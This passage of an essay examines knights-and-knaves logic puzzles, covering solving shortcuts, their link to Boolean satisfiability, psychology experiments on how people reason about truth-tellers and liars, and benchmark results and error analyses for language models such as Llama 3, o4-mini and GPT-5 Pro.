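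A written solution can hide the fact that a puzzle can be solved without supposing anything. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, Isabella says that Alexander is a knight if and only if he is a knave. This can't be true, so Isabella is a knave. Alexander and David both say that she is a knight (David adds that Aurora is a knave), so both are knaves. Aurora calls David a knight, so she is a knave. Zoey says that Aurora is a knave if and only if Isabella is a knight, which is false, so Zoey is a knave too. The Reasoner's solution to the same puzzle takes 13 steps. It first assumes that David is a knight, then tries Aurora as a knight and as a knave, returns to David, and doesn't reach Isabella until step 8.

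Even complicated puzzles can be solved without supposing anything. Mohamadi and colleagues label puzzles "hard" according to their nested conditionals and "if and only if" statements. In their hard example, Eurydice's remark begins, "if Eurydice is a knight then". A knave can't say this, because the "if" part would be false, which would make the whole statement true. So Eurydice is a knight, and the "then" part of her remark is true. In that part, she says that Thorsten is a knight if and only if at least one of three things is true. One is that Eurydice is a knight, so Thorsten is a knight too.

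Since Thorsten is a knight, Henry's remark reduces to "Victoria is a knave", so Henry and Victoria are different types. Quillan's remark is conditional on their being the same type. That condition is false, so the remark is true and Quillan is a knight. Victoria's remark is then also true, which makes her a knight and Henry a knave. This matches the published answer, and again no branch was needed.

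Proving that no knave can say "If I am a knight, then…" requires supposing that a knave says it, but a solver who already knows the rule can apply it without supposing anything. Experienced solvers do the same with the rule that no islander says "I am a knave". A model trained on many worked solutions may have learned several such rules.

### Stopping at the first answer that fits

A solver who expects exactly one answer can stop at the first combination that fits. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) prints a puzzle with a solution of this kind. The solution assumes that Alexander is a knight, finds no contradiction, does the same for Lily and for Samuel, and stops. Its answer is right, but it checks only one of the eight possible combinations.

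*Knights and Knaves*, a Kansas State University textbook page, first finds that Ava can be a knight and Bob a knave. It gives the answer only after supposing that Ava is a knave and deriving a contradiction.

A solver who stops early still makes suppositions, and may follow long chains of consequences from them, but never has to withdraw any if the first guesses happen to be right. A solver can also guess complete combinations and check each one, without working out any consequences. In random order, this would take 4.5 attempts on average with three characters and 128.5 with eight. All of these solvers would get full marks for exact-match accuracy.

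### Handing the puzzle to another program

A language model can also translate a puzzle into a formal language and let a solver program find the answer. The translation doesn't require a language model. *A Puzzle-Based Dataset for Natural Language Inference* used hand-written grammar rules to turn sentences such as "Bart tells you that Rex and Dave are both knights or both knaves" into logic.

Szeider (2026), in *ASP-Bench*, tested a system in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a logic program, runs it and uses any error messages to repair it. In one puzzle, Alice calls Bob a knave, Bob says that Alice and Charlie are of the same type, and Charlie calls Alice a knight. The logic program lets each person be a knight or not, and then lists eight forbidden combinations, such as Alice and Bob both being knights. The solver looks for an assignment that contains none of these combinations. The system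 solved all 128 problems in the collection, including this one, in every run.

(The puzzle hardly needs a solver. Charlie's remark means that he and Alice are of the same type. Bob says exactly that, so Bob is a knight, and Alice and Charlie are knaves.)

In a system like this, the solver program does any searching through possibilities. The language model has to understand that a knave's remark is false and express this correctly in code. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* cites a comparison of several solvers in which accuracy depended heavily on how well models could write in each solver's language. A perfect score for the combined system is therefore evidence that the model can translate the puzzles into code, but little evidence that it could have followed a supposition itself.

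*Rewarding Novel Deductions* instead uses a solver to judge a model's steps during training. The model writes each step in ordinary language and, usually, as a formula as well. A formula earns a reward if it follows from the premises but not already from the earlier steps. By these rules, a model that wrote "Pinky is a knight" as a formula would lose points for a contradiction, even if it meant this only as a supposition, while "Pinky is a knave" would earn a reward. The model can still make suppositions in ordinary language, but the conclusion earns a reward however the model reached it.

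### Does the link to satisfiability make the puzzles a strong test?

Xie and colleagues argue that a model's performance on the puzzles can be an important indication of its reasoning ability, because making the encoded formula true is an instance of the Boolean satisfiability problem. This was the first problem proved to be NP-complete, which roughly means that any problem whose solutions are easy to check can be rewritten as a satisfiability problem.

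Their argument is missing a step. That every puzzle can be written as a satisfiability problem shows only that the puzzles are no harder than satisfiability. To show that they are as hard, one has to turn any formula into a puzzle, which is possible if remarks can be as long as one likes. Take a formula F, let each letter stand for a character who says "I am a knight", and add a speaker who says, "If I am a knight, then F." As with Eurydice, the speaker must be a knight and F must be true, so the puzzle has a solution exactly when F can be made true.

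The general form of the puzzle is as hard as satisfiability, but this result concerns the worst cases among puzzles of unlimited size. The test puzzles are small. Eight characters allow only 256 combinations of truth-tellers and liars, which a computer can check almost instantly and a patient person could check in an afternoon. Xie and colleagues also limit how long and how deeply nested each remark can be. There are about 10^24 possible puzzles with eight characters, which makes the puzzles hard to memorise but does not make any one of them hard to solve.

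The theory also doesn't identify which puzzles are difficult. Linear puzzles are satisfiability problems too, but Gaussian elimination solves them quickly. Difficulty also depends on notation. *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I* (2011), a survey, explains that the number of "or" statements needed to express a linear equation grows exponentially with the equation's length. A solver who works through those statements may struggle with a puzzle that someone else solves by adding a few equations.

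The link does show that the format can express almost any logical condition. Whether a particular puzzle tests suppositional reasoning depends on the remarks in it.

### Choosing puzzles on which the shortcuts fail

A tester can't rule out every method that avoids suppositions. If a puzzle has one answer, that answer follows from the formula, so a solver can always find it with a truth table. But a tester can discard the puzzles that have easy shortcuts and make the remaining methods laborious.

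The easiest check is to give a solver program one remark at a time, along with the rules of the island, and test whether that remark alone settles anyone's identity. It does if that person cannot be a knight or cannot be a knave. This catches both of Eurydice's remarks. The tester can then run Gaussian elimination on all the linear remarks together, which catches the puzzle about Alice, Bob and Charlie. If either check identifies even one character, the tester discards the puzzle. The Greeny puzzle and the one with A's "if" pass both checks, but they can still be solved with a few lines of algebra, so passing rules out only the simplest shortcuts.

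Adding characters makes truth tables impractical by hand, since twelve characters already require 4,096 rows. A model with programming tools or a solver could still check every row, so the tester would have to withhold them.

The tester can keep solvers from relying on a promised unique answer by mixing in puzzles with no solution or several, and asking whether each character is a knight, a knave or undetermined. A solver who has found only one consistent combination can't justify answering "undetermined". Mäsak's contest already required programs to report every solution, or that none existed, and Mondorf and Plank suggest extending TruthQuest with puzzles of both kinds. The tester should also vary which characters are knights, so that a solver who always starts by supposing that the first speaker is a knight will often have to abandon that supposition.

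The discarded puzzles are still useful for comparison. The tester can pair each puzzle that passed with a discarded one, matching them for the number of characters and the length and wording of the remarks. If a model does well on the puzzles with shortcuts and badly on their partners, its errors probably don't come from misreading the remarks or losing track of the names.

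## How do people solve these puzzles, and what do they find hard?

To learn how people solve these puzzles, psychologists have looked at which ones people get wrong, how long they take and whether hints help. Much of this work grew out of a dispute over whether people reason by applying rules or by imagining possibilities.

### Rips and the rules of the island

The dispute began with the American psychologist Lance Rips. In *The Psychology of Knights and Knaves* (1989), he argued that people have inference rules in their minds, much like the rules of natural deduction, and solve the puzzles by applying them. To these general rules he added four about the island:

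- If a speaker is a knight, what the speaker says is true.
- If a speaker is a knave, what the speaker says is false.
- Anyone who is not a knave is a knight.
- Anyone who is not a knight is a knave.

On Rips's account, a solver begins by supposing that the first speaker is a knight and uses the rules to work out what follows. If this leads to a contradiction, the solver goes back and treats the speaker as a knave. If anyone's type is still undecided after that, the solver has to make another supposition.

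*Who is telling the truth* (Byrne, Johnson-Laird and Handley, 1993) gives a puzzle with two speakers. A says, "I am a knight and B is a knight." B says, "A is a knave."

Even this short puzzle takes two suppositions, each of which leads to a contradiction. The solver first supposes that A is a knight. A's remark is then true, so B is a knight. But then B's remark is also true, so A is a knave, which contradicts the supposition. A is therefore a knave, and A's remark is false. This doesn't settle what B is, because A's being a knave is enough to make the remark false. The solver next supposes that B is a knave. B's remark is then false, so A is not a knave, which contradicts the first result. B is therefore a knight.

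Elqayam (2005) explains in *Mental Models, Model-theoretic Semantics, and the Psychosemantic Conception of Truth* that Rips had a philosophical reason for choosing such puzzles. Rips thought of reasoning as manipulating symbols according to their form, without regard to their meaning, and puzzles about who is telling the truth seem to be the hardest test of that view. His rules treat "knight" as a label that lets the solver copy a remark into the proof, and "knave" as one that lets the solver copy it with "not" in front. If these rules could predict how people do on the puzzles, a theory of reasoning could apparently manage without any notion of truth.

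Rips's participants read what two or three speakers said and had to work out who was a knight and who was a knave. In his first experiment, they solved only about a fifth of the puzzles. They did better on puzzles that took fewer steps to solve with the rules in his theory. When Rips timed people on simpler puzzles, those with fewer steps also took less time. The theory predicts both results, but they are not strong evidence for its rules, because a puzzle with a long derivation probably gives people more to keep track of whatever method they use.

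### Johnson-Laird and Byrne's shorter strategies

In *Meta-logical Puzzles* (1990), Philip Johnson-Laird and Ruth Byrne replied that people reason with mental models, which represent the situations a sentence describes, rather than with formal rules. According to this theory, a reasoner forms a model of each premise, draws a conclusion from the models and looks for a counterexample. To save effort, people at first represent only the situations that a sentence mentions and in which it is true. For "if p, then q", they picture p and q together and just make a mental note that there are other possibilities.

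Johnson-Laird and Byrne objected that Rips's procedure demands too much of memory. The solver has to remember the current supposition, everything that follows from it and the point to go back to if it fails. The burden grows when a knave makes an "and" statement, because the statement must be false, which leaves three possibilities, and each may have its own consequences. They accepted that people can follow the full chain of consequences but thought most people were unlikely to do so. They argued that people notice how their own reasoning is going and find ways to shorten it, and they described four of these shortcuts.

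The simple chain starts out like Rips's procedure, but the solver gives up as soon as a supposition leads to a choice between alternatives. This is enough for some puzzles. Suppose A says, "B and I are of the same type," B says, "C is a knave," and C says, "A is a knave." If A is a knight, so is B, which makes C a knave. C's remark about A is then false, which is consistent with C being a knave. If A is a knave, A's remark is false, so B is a knight. That makes C a knave who has told the truth about A, which is impossible. Each step in both branches has a single outcome, so the solver never has to keep alternatives in mind.

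The circular strategy is for remarks that speakers make about themselves. The solver works out what immediately follows if the remark is true and what immediately follows if it is false, ignoring everyone else's remarks. One of Elqayam's examples is "Either I am a knave or my friend here is a knight." A knave who said this would be telling the truth, so the speaker must be a knight. Since the "knave" half is false, the other half must be true, and the friend is a knight too.

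In hypothesise-and-match, the solver refutes one supposition and then looks for a speaker who has already stated the result. In the puzzle with A and B above, the solver shows that A is a knave, as before. B said that A is a knave, so B is a knight, and the solver doesn't need to work through a second supposition.

The same-assertion-and-match strategy applies when two speakers make the same assertion. For example, A and B both say, "C is a knave," and C says, "A is a knight and B is a knave." A and B make the same assertion, so they must be the same type. C says they are different types, so C is a knave. A and B therefore told the truth and are knights.

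The two matching strategies rely on a backward inference, which goes from what is true to the speaker's type. If B says that A is a knave, and A is a knave, then B is a knight. A forward inference starts with the speaker's type instead, so if B is a knight, then A must be a knave. None of Rips's four rules allows a backward inference in one step, so his solver has to suppose that B is a knave and derive a contradiction.

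Johnson-Laird and Byrne also reanalysed Rips's data and, Elqayam reports, found that people did better on puzzles that one of the shorter strategies can solve than on puzzles that require the full chain. This favours Johnson-Laird and Byrne's account, though the two explanations overlap, since a puzzle with a shortcut may well have a short derivation too.

### Are the strategies ad hoc?

Jonathan Evans, another psychologist of reasoning, commented on the exchange. Rips answered his critics in 1990, arguing that the shorter strategies were ad hoc and that most of them lacked evidence. The complaint has some force, because a theorist who can add a new strategy for every group of puzzles that people find easy can fit almost any set of results. Same-assertion-and-match looks especially vulnerable, because it needs two speakers who agree and a third who says they are of different types.

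Schroyens (1997), in *Meta-Propositional Reasoning About the Truth or Falsity of Propositions*, compared the rule theory with the mental-model theory and concluded that the strategies proposed by both sides were largely ad hoc additions. Neither the rules nor the mental models specify where a solver should begin or when to stop, so each side had to add a strategy separately.

Findings about the shortcuts conflict. In the first of three experiments with puzzles of this kind, reported in Byrne and Handley's *Reasoning strategies for suppositional deductions* (1997), people made backward as well as forward inferences and used them to narrow down the alternatives. Schroyens reviewed a series of his own studies that controlled for confounding features of earlier work, and found little evidence of the backward shortcut. He was disagreeing with both Byrne and Handley and a paper he had published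 with two colleagues a year earlier.

But his studies went against Rips on another point, because people who started from one supposition did not always search through the remaining possibilities. In one of his examples, A says that he is a liar if and only if B is a liar, and B says that A is a truth-teller. If A tells the truth, B isn't a liar either, and B's remark is true, as it should be. Someone who stops here has the right answer but hasn't checked the case in which A is a liar. In that case A's remark is false, so B must be a truth-teller. But B has wrongly called A a truth-teller, so A can't be a liar.

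Stopping early fits the theory of mental models better. According to that theory, people look for counterexamples by default but don't always finish looking.

### Is supposing itself the hard part?

People might fail at these puzzles because the speakers' remarks are complicated, and not because making suppositions is hard. To separate the two difficulties, Byrne, Handley and Johnson-Laird (1995), in *Reasoning from Suppositions*, gave people a supposition and asked only whether it was consistent with the remarks. In one problem, Ann says that she and Beth are both telling the truth, and Beth says that Ann is telling the truth. People were asked whether Ann could be telling the truth while Beth is lying. The answer is no, because if Ann is telling the truth, then so is Beth.

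People found the problems about truthfulness harder than comparison problems that used factual remarks, such as Ann saying that she and Beth live in Dublin. The truthfulness problems were just as hard when the speakers were ordinary people who sometimes told the truth and sometimes lied, so the island's strange inhabitants did not cause the difficulty.

The comparison is a good one, but the two kinds of remark differ in more than their subject. If Ann is telling the truth about Dublin, the solver learns only where two people live. If she is telling the truth about Beth's honesty, the solver also learns that Beth's remark is true and must work out what follows from it. These further steps may account for some of the extra difficulty.

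The experimenters supplied the suppositions, so the result also doesn't measure any difficulty people have in thinking of one. Byrne and Handley found that this was a source of difficulty too. In their second experiment, removing the need to suppose anything about one of the individuals did not make the puzzles easier. The two findings are compatible if the difficulty is in starting to make suppositions at all, rather than in how many people they must cover, but other explanations are possible.

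In their third experiment, people became faster and more accurate with practice even though nobody told them whether their answers were right, so they must have learned from the puzzles or from observing how they solved them. Johnson-Laird and Byrne's view that solvers monitor and improve their own reasoning would explain this well, but so would the simpler idea that people get quicker and more careful at applying the same rules.

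### Why a wrong hint hurts

Hints offer another way to study suppositions. In the puzzle where A says that A and B are both knights and B calls A a knave, a tester might give the false hint that A is a knight. A solver who treats hints purely as suppositions should find this at least as useful as the correct hint, that A is a knave. Supposing that A is a knight quickly leads to a contradiction, which proves that A is a knave. Supposing that A is a knave leads to no contradiction, so the solver must still try the alternative to prove anything.

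In *Meta-Propositional Reasoning with Knight-Knave Problems*, Schroyens, Schaeken and d'Ydewalle (1996) gave some participants a correct hypothesis as a hint, some an incorrect one and others none. Participants given a correct hypothesis got more answers right than those given none, and those given an incorrect one got fewer right. An earlier experiment by Byrne and Handley, which also had a separate control group, found that incorrect hypotheses did no harm.

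The participants might have taken the hypothesis as a fact. Schroyens and colleagues reworded it in a second experiment to prevent this, but the results were the same. They concluded that people were trying to verify the hypothesis, looking for signs that it was right instead of checking whether it failed. In a third experiment they gave people double hypotheses, so that there was no longer a single one to verify. Accuracy was now the same whether the hypotheses were correct, incorrect or absent. This supports their explanation, although it would also have happened if people had ignored both hypotheses.

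If the explanation is right, people have trouble both following a chain of consequences and being ready to drop the supposition it starts from. Reasoning from a supposition requires both, but someone who is trying to confirm the supposition is not fully prepared to drop it.

### Assuming that speakers tell the truth

Rips and his opponents agreed that people usually begin a truth-teller and liar puzzle by assuming that the first speaker tells the truth. In their 2010 paper on everyday rules, Schroyens and colleagues call this the Gricean hypothesis, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in conversation expect one another to cooperate, which includes trying to say only what is true. According to the paper, the hypothesis fits both the errors people make and which puzzles they find easier.

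In the paper's example, Walter says that if he speaks the truth, then Jonathan is lying, and Jonathan says that Walter is a liar. Someone who begins by trusting Walter concludes at once that Jonathan is lying. Jonathan's remark is then false, which fits his being a liar, so the puzzle seems solved. The answer is correct in this case because no liar can make a remark that begins "if I speak the truth" (the same rule identified Eurydice as a knight in the hard puzzle).

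Even people with no expectations about the islanders' honesty might start by assuming that a speaker is truthful, because that case takes less work. A knight's "and" statement gives the solver two facts, while a knave's leaves three possibilities.

In the second experiment by Byrne and colleagues in 1995, people had to suppose that the speakers were lying and work out some matter of fact. The supposition stayed the same across three settings, in which the speakers were friends confiding what their personalities were like, business rivals advertising products, or computers printing out the characteristics of their programs. People found the inferences harder with the friends than in either of the other settings. The work of turning a statement into its opposite can't easily explain this difference. It seems that people expect friends to be honest with each other and find it harder to reason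 against that expectation.

### "I am a knight"

A solver learns nothing from the remark "I am a knight," but people tend to believe it. In *The Limits of Supposing*, Elqayam, Handley and Evans (2005) report that most people judge "I am a knight and snow is white" to be true, often treating it just like "The sky is blue and snow is white." They usually judge "I am a knave and snow is white" to be neither true nor false.

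Elqayam and colleagues attribute the difference to what makes people stop thinking. Someone who hears "I am a knight" imagines that the speaker is a knight, finds no contradiction and looks no further. Someone who hears "I am a knave" imagines a knave, notices that a knave couldn't say this because it would be true, then tries a knight and finds another contradiction. After going back and forth between the two, they conclude that the remark has no truth value.

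Elqayam reports the same effect in three experiments with college and university students. In a typical result, participants called 50 percent of the compound remarks containing "I am a knight" either true or false, compared with 23 percent of those containing "I am a knave".

This habit could easily go unnoticed in an ordinary puzzle. In the one with Greeny, Bluey and Pinky, Bluey truthfully says "I am a knight." A solver who simply believes the statement identifies Bluey correctly, without having to work out what follows from Pinky's lie.

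### What counts as a mistake?

Elqayam objects to the whole line of research. She argues that experimenters can't count errors without first choosing a theory of truth, and that none of the several available theories has authority over the others. In particular, logicians have proposed different ways of handling sentences that are neither true nor false. She thinks Johnson-Laird and Byrne accepted Rips's way of scoring answers too readily and missed the chance to study how people understand truth.

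In one puzzle from this research, an islander says, "If I am a knave, then snow is white." By the usual rules of the puzzles, an "if–then" statement with a true "then" part is true, so only a knight could say this. But according to Elqayam and colleagues, about 70 to 80 percent of people answer that neither a knight nor a knave could say it.

These people are wrong by the usual rules, but they may be right if "I am a knave" has no truth value. The logician Stephen Kleene described two ways of evaluating a longer sentence that contains such a part. In one, an "if-then" statement is still true whenever its "then" part is true, so the majority is still wrong. In the other, a sentence has no truth value if any part of it lacks one, so the majority is right.

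Elqayam and colleagues tested such remarks on 94 participants, most of them students at the University of Plymouth. In one problem, Anne says, "If I am a knight then I live in Emerald City." Participants learned that 150 knights live in Emerald City and 50 in Opal City, and that each city has 400 knaves. They estimated how likely it was that Anne was a knight or, in another version, that she was telling the truth.

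Under the usual rules, the answer does not depend on the numbers. No knave can say anything that begins "If I am a knight", so Anne is certainly a knight, and she lives in Emerald City. The participants, however, gave higher estimates when three quarters of the knights lived in Emerald City than when only a quarter did. Their estimates closely resembled those for an ordinary remark, "If I am a teacher then I live in Emerald City." The researchers had predicted this and did not consider it a mistake. People normally judge an "if–then" statement by imagining that the "if" part is true and asking how likely the "then" part would be.

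Other participants heard a speaker say, "If I am a knave then I live in Emerald City." The researchers expected reasoning to break down, with people giving the remark no chance of being true and no chance of being false. Some did, but on average, estimates of the chance that it was true rose and fell with the numbers much as they did for the knights, but were about ten percentage points lower. Elqayam and colleagues suggest that some participants ignored the paradox and treated the remark as an ordinary "if–then" statement. By the usual rules, though, the remark is not paradoxical, because any knight could say it, and so could a knave who lives somewhere else.

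The objection matters most for remarks like these, where speakers refer to their own honesty. It matters much less when a puzzle's instructions state that every remark is either true or false and explain how to read "if–then", and when the remarks have exactly one solution. A person who then calls Greeny a knave is wrong by the rules they were given. But the experimenter can't tell from the wrong answer whether the person reasoned badly from those rules or followed the rules of ordinary conversation, in which "if" usually means more than the instructions say and people usually tell the truth.

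## How well do language models solve them, and what mistakes do they make?

Language models usually write out their steps, so a tester can read a failed solution and look for the step that went wrong. In 2024, Mondorf and Plank gave the TruthQuest puzzles to six models, scored the answers and had people search hundreds of the solutions for mistakes. Much better models have appeared since, but the mistakes these six made are a useful baseline for judging what has changed.

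### TruthQuest and its scores

TruthQuest has 2,400 puzzles, divided into three sets of 800 that differ in what the characters can say. Each set has 200 puzzles for each number of characters from three to six. In set S, a character says "I am a knight", calls someone else a knight or a knave, or joins two claims about others with "and". Set I adds "if–then" statements and set E adds "if and only if" statements, but no character in either set says "I am a knight".

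The six models were three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and Mixtral 8x7B from the French company Mistral. Anyone can download them. A program extracted each model's final answer, and a small language model did this instead when the answer was in an unexpected format. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly.

Five of the models did little better than guessing at random whether each character lies. Given only the puzzle and instructions, they solved 7 to 21 percent of the three-character puzzles, where chance is 13 percent, and at most 5 percent of the six-character puzzles, where chance is 2 percent. Llama 3 70B, the larger of the two Llama 3 models, did best. The table gives its scores in percent, first without examples and then with eight worked examples in the prompt.

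| | 3 characters | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tossing | 13 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Set S, no examples | 29 | 22 | 13 | 10 |
| Set S, eight worked examples | 60 | 26 | 21 | 20 |
| Set I, no examples | 32 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Set I, eight worked examples | 33 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Set E, no examples | 29 | 18 | 11 | 6 |
| Set E, eight worked examples | 37 | 20 | 12 | 10 |

The examples helped only when they included the reasoning. When given eight solved puzzles without the steps, the model still solved only 22 percent of the smallest puzzles in set S. It solved 23 percent when asked to reason step by step without being shown how. Even full worked examples made little difference on set I.

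Exact-match accuracy drops as puzzles grow even if a model gets no worse at identifying each character, which could explain most of Llama 3 70B's fall from 29 to 10 percent on set S. If a model were equally reliable on every character and its errors were independent, its score with six characters would be the square of its score with three. The square of 29 percent is about 8 percent, close to the actual score. This is only a rough guide, because one wrong identity tends to cause others, so the errors were surely not independent. With eight worked examples, the same calculation gives 36 percent, but the model scored 20. The examples seem to have taught it something that worked on small puzzles but failed on larger ones.

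Some scores were below chance. Llama 3 8B solved 7 percent of the three-character puzzles in set S, or about 14 puzzles, while random guessing would solve 25 on average. Random guessing always assigns every character a type, but a model may contradict itself or write that a character's identity is impossible to determine, and it gets no credit in either case.

### Do some of the puzzles have two answers?

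The program that selected the puzzles could have accepted some with two answers if it treated "I am a knight" as proof that the speaker is a knight, as Mondorf and Plank's printed formula does. Suppose A says, "I am a knight," and B says, "A is a knight." They may both be knights or both be knaves, but the formula allows only the first answer. A model that answered that both are knaves would get no credit, even though that answer is also correct.

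The puzzles printed in the paper show no sign of this. Three of them contain the remark, and each has exactly one answer under the correct encoding. A program using the faulty formula would have discarded one of these three, the puzzle whose three characters are all liars. The researchers also state on the dataset's download page, MaiNLP's *TruthQuest*, that every puzzle has a unique solution.

Three puzzles are too few to show that all of set S is sound. But the low scores don't depend on whether it is, because Llama 3 70B, when given no examples, scored about as low on the two sets where nobody says "I am a knight".

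### Six kinds of mistake

Mondorf and Plank identified six kinds of mistake in a first reading of the models' solutions. Their examples all come from the puzzle in which Greeny says Pinky is a knave, Bluey says "I am a knight", and Pinky says Greeny is a knight and Bluey is a knave.

| Mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| Misquoting a remark | The model writes that Bluey called Pinky and Greeny knaves. |
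| Taking a remark as true | The model concludes that Greeny is a knight and Bluey a knave because Pinky said so. |
| Confusing truth and lies | The model assumes that knights lie, or that knights talk only about other knights. |
| Misunderstanding "and", "if" and similar words | The model treats Pinky as a knave but misses that the lie leaves three possibilities for Greeny and Bluey. |
| Giving no reason | The model asserts that Greeny is a knave and offers no argument. |
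| Contradicting itself | The model deduces that Greeny is a knight and later writes that Greeny is a knave, without dealing with the conflict. |

Two students with experience of labelling data practised by solving puzzles by hand and discussing sample solutions with the researchers. They then read 360 solutions: 120 each from Llama 3 8B without examples, Llama 3 70B without examples, and Llama 3 70B with four worked examples. Working separately, both students marked which of the six mistakes each solution contained.

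Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.70 overall, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It varied a good deal between categories, and was about zero for conclusions without a reason in the solutions that Llama 3 70B wrote when given worked examples. Mondorf and Plank attribute this to how rarely the mistake occurred there, which left few cases for calculating kappa.

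Llama 3 8B made many kinds of mistake, and it often confused truth and lies or contradicted itself. Llama 3 70B with worked examples mostly failed by not working out what follows if a statement is false. Size and examples both seem to have helped, since Llama 3 70B without examples confused truth and lies less often than the smaller model but more often than it did with examples.

Mondorf and Plank also had GPT-4 label 9,600 solutions, including all 2,400 from Llama 2 7B, for about $250. Its labels showed a similar overall mix of mistakes to the students' labels, but agreement on individual solutions was only 0.34. According to GPT-4's labels, Llama 2 7B, the weakest model it checked, was the only one that frequently took remarks as true. This is a little surprising, because these puzzles differ from ordinary deduction tests in that the solver doesn't know which remarks to trust. The other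 models usually allowed for lies but then had trouble saying what a lie implied.

Johnson-Laird and Byrne had pointed to a similar difficulty in people. The result complicates using the puzzles to test suppositions, because a model can handle suppositions well and still get a negation wrong.

One of the printed solutions reaches the right answer despite an error in its reasoning. In the puzzle, A says that B is a knave if and only if C is a knave, B calls C a knave, and C calls A a knave. The model supposes that B is a knight, correctly derives a contradiction and concludes that B is a knave. It also correctly works out that C is a knight and A is a knave. But it then writes that A's lie means B and C are of the same type, when it means that they are of different types. From this and B's being a knave, it concludes that C must be a knight, which is true but doesn't follow. Exact-match scoring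 gives the solution full credit because all three identities are right.

In the opposite case, the model mishandles a supposition in a way that none of the six categories covers. In another printed solution, A says that F is a knave and F says, "I am a knight." The model supposes that A is a knave, infers that F is a knight and calls this a contradiction. There is no contradiction, because a knave would call a knight a knave. The model rules out the correct branch and then gets all six characters wrong. The sample labels for this solution record an unsupported conclusion and a later self-contradiction, but not the invented contradiction near the start. Mondorf and Plank say that their list of categories isn't exhaustive.

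### Reasoning models on larger islands

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024, a few months after TruthQuest. In a master's thesis at the University of Groningen, *Exploring the Limitations of LLMs Logical Reasoning Capabilities*, Scholz (2025) compared one of them, o1-mini, and o4-mini, released in April 2025, with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a non-reasoning model from Google.

Scholz wrote a generator that varies a puzzle's difficulty by changing how many people are in it and how many of the others each person talks about. Each remark joins several claims with "and". For example, in a country where chefs lie and hairdressers tell the truth, someone might say that Duff is not a hairdresser and Randall is not a hairdresser. Everyone is the subject of at least one remark, and nobody talks about themselves. The program draws the names, occupations and places at random and keeps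 a puzzle only if it has exactly one solution.

Scholz's prompt also explains that an "and" statement is false if either side is false. Most of Llama 3 70B's mistakes had involved false statements, and TruthQuest gave no such help with them, so it is risky to compare scores across the two tests.

Scores in Scholz's test varied widely between models. With three people, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 70 percent of the puzzles, o1-mini 98 percent and o4-mini 99 percent. With five people, Gemini scored at most 43 percent and o1-mini at least 90 percent. Over all the puzzles with three to five people, Gemini averaged 46 percent, o1-mini 93 percent and o4-mini 97 percent.

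Scholz then gave o4-mini puzzles with up to 17 people, which allow up to 131,072 combinations of truth-tellers and liars. Its accuracy declined gradually as the puzzles got larger, and its lowest score was 60 percent, for 17 people who each talked about 12 others. Each setting had 100 puzzles, so a score near 60 percent could easily be five points off, and the lowest of several dozen scores is probably due partly to bad luck. The downward trend is more reliable than that single score.

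Oddly, for a given puzzle size, o4-mini generally did best when each remark covered either the fewest or the most people the generator allowed, and it never scored below 80 percent at those two extremes. The amount of text can't explain this. Seventeen people make 204 claims in total if each discusses 12 others and 272 if each discusses all 16 others, yet o4-mini did better on the longer puzzles.

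Scholz suggests that a truth-teller's remark is quicker to check when it is short, while a liar's is easy to expose when it is long, because one false claim is enough. The structure of the puzzles suggests another reason. If everyone talks about everyone else, assuming that one person is a knight settles all the other identities, so there are only 17 such assumptions to test, plus the possibility that everyone is a knave. If each remark covers two people, a lie leaves only three possibilities for that pair. Remarks about 12 people have neither advantage. If the speaker is a knight, four people are still undecided, and if the speaker is a knave, the lie rules out just one of 4,096 combinations for the 12 people described.

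Scholz proposes that Gemini's accuracy falls because the model has a fixed chance of making a mistake at each step, so longer solutions go wrong more often. These mistakes could be very rare. If o4-mini checked each of the 204 claims once and got one check in 400 wrong, it would solve 60 percent of the puzzles. At the same rate, it would solve 51 percent of the puzzles with 272 claims, but it actually solved at least 80 percent. A constant error rate can therefore explain the results only if it applies to the inferences a solver has to make, and the number of inferences depends on how quickly each supposition settles other people's identities.

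o4-mini also wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew. Researchers at Apple had reported in 2025 that on some other puzzles reasoning models start to write less once the difficulty passes a certain point, and that their accuracy collapses. Scholz saw neither effect. The thesis points out that o4-mini's solutions were still shorter than the length at which some of Apple's models broke down, so a collapse on still larger islands remains possible.

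### Longer webs of lies

Models from the same period did worse on the Web of Lies task in BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Kazemi and colleagues reported in February 2025 that OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high-effort setting, scored 43 percent. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 29.5 percent, and GPT-4o scored 14.5 percent. Random guessing would score 5.5 percent.

Some of the questions come from LiveBench. The rest are of a new type in which the solver can't determine whether certain people are honest but can still draw conclusions from what they say. For example, if Gus and Hal each call the other a liar, exactly one of them is honest, but the solver may be unable to tell which. If Ida says that exactly one of them tells the truth, she is honest. A solver can show this by supposing first that Gus is honest and then that he lies, a kind of reasoning the original Web of Lies never required.

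The scores are low partly because the researchers made each task harder until two Google models both scored below 70 percent. Kazemi and colleagues also found that most scores below the guessing rate came from models that wrote past the length they could handle, so their output degenerated before they reached an answer. This may explain why Qwen 2.5 7B, a small Chinese model, scored 2.5 percent on Web of Lies.

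Scores on the task soon improved. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, from May 2026, reports that a model scored 90 percent when given tuned instructions that prescribe a strategy.

### Where the strongest models stand

o4-mini was a small model even when it was new, and a 2025 result for it says little about the limits of the best models at the end of 2026. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* gives some idea of where larger models had got to by April 2026.

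*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on other kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. One is Boolean satisfiability, the form a truth-teller and liar puzzle takes when it is encoded as a formula. Across all the models tested, breakdowns occurred mostly at the higher levels and were most noticeable in three kinds of puzzle, including satisfiability. GPT-5 Pro did best and was almost equally competent on every kind of puzzle, followed by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Both held up at higher levels of difficulty than the other models, and both already have successors.

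Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models of early 2026 could also write and check off suppositions in formal proofs almost without error. Given this result and o1-mini's 98 percent in the Groningen test, today's best models very likely solve puzzles of TruthQuest's size nearly every time. If errors return, they probably do so in puzzles with many more islanders, or with remarks that leave many possibilities open. Testing a current model on puzzles from Scholz's generator with 17 or more people would show where errors return.

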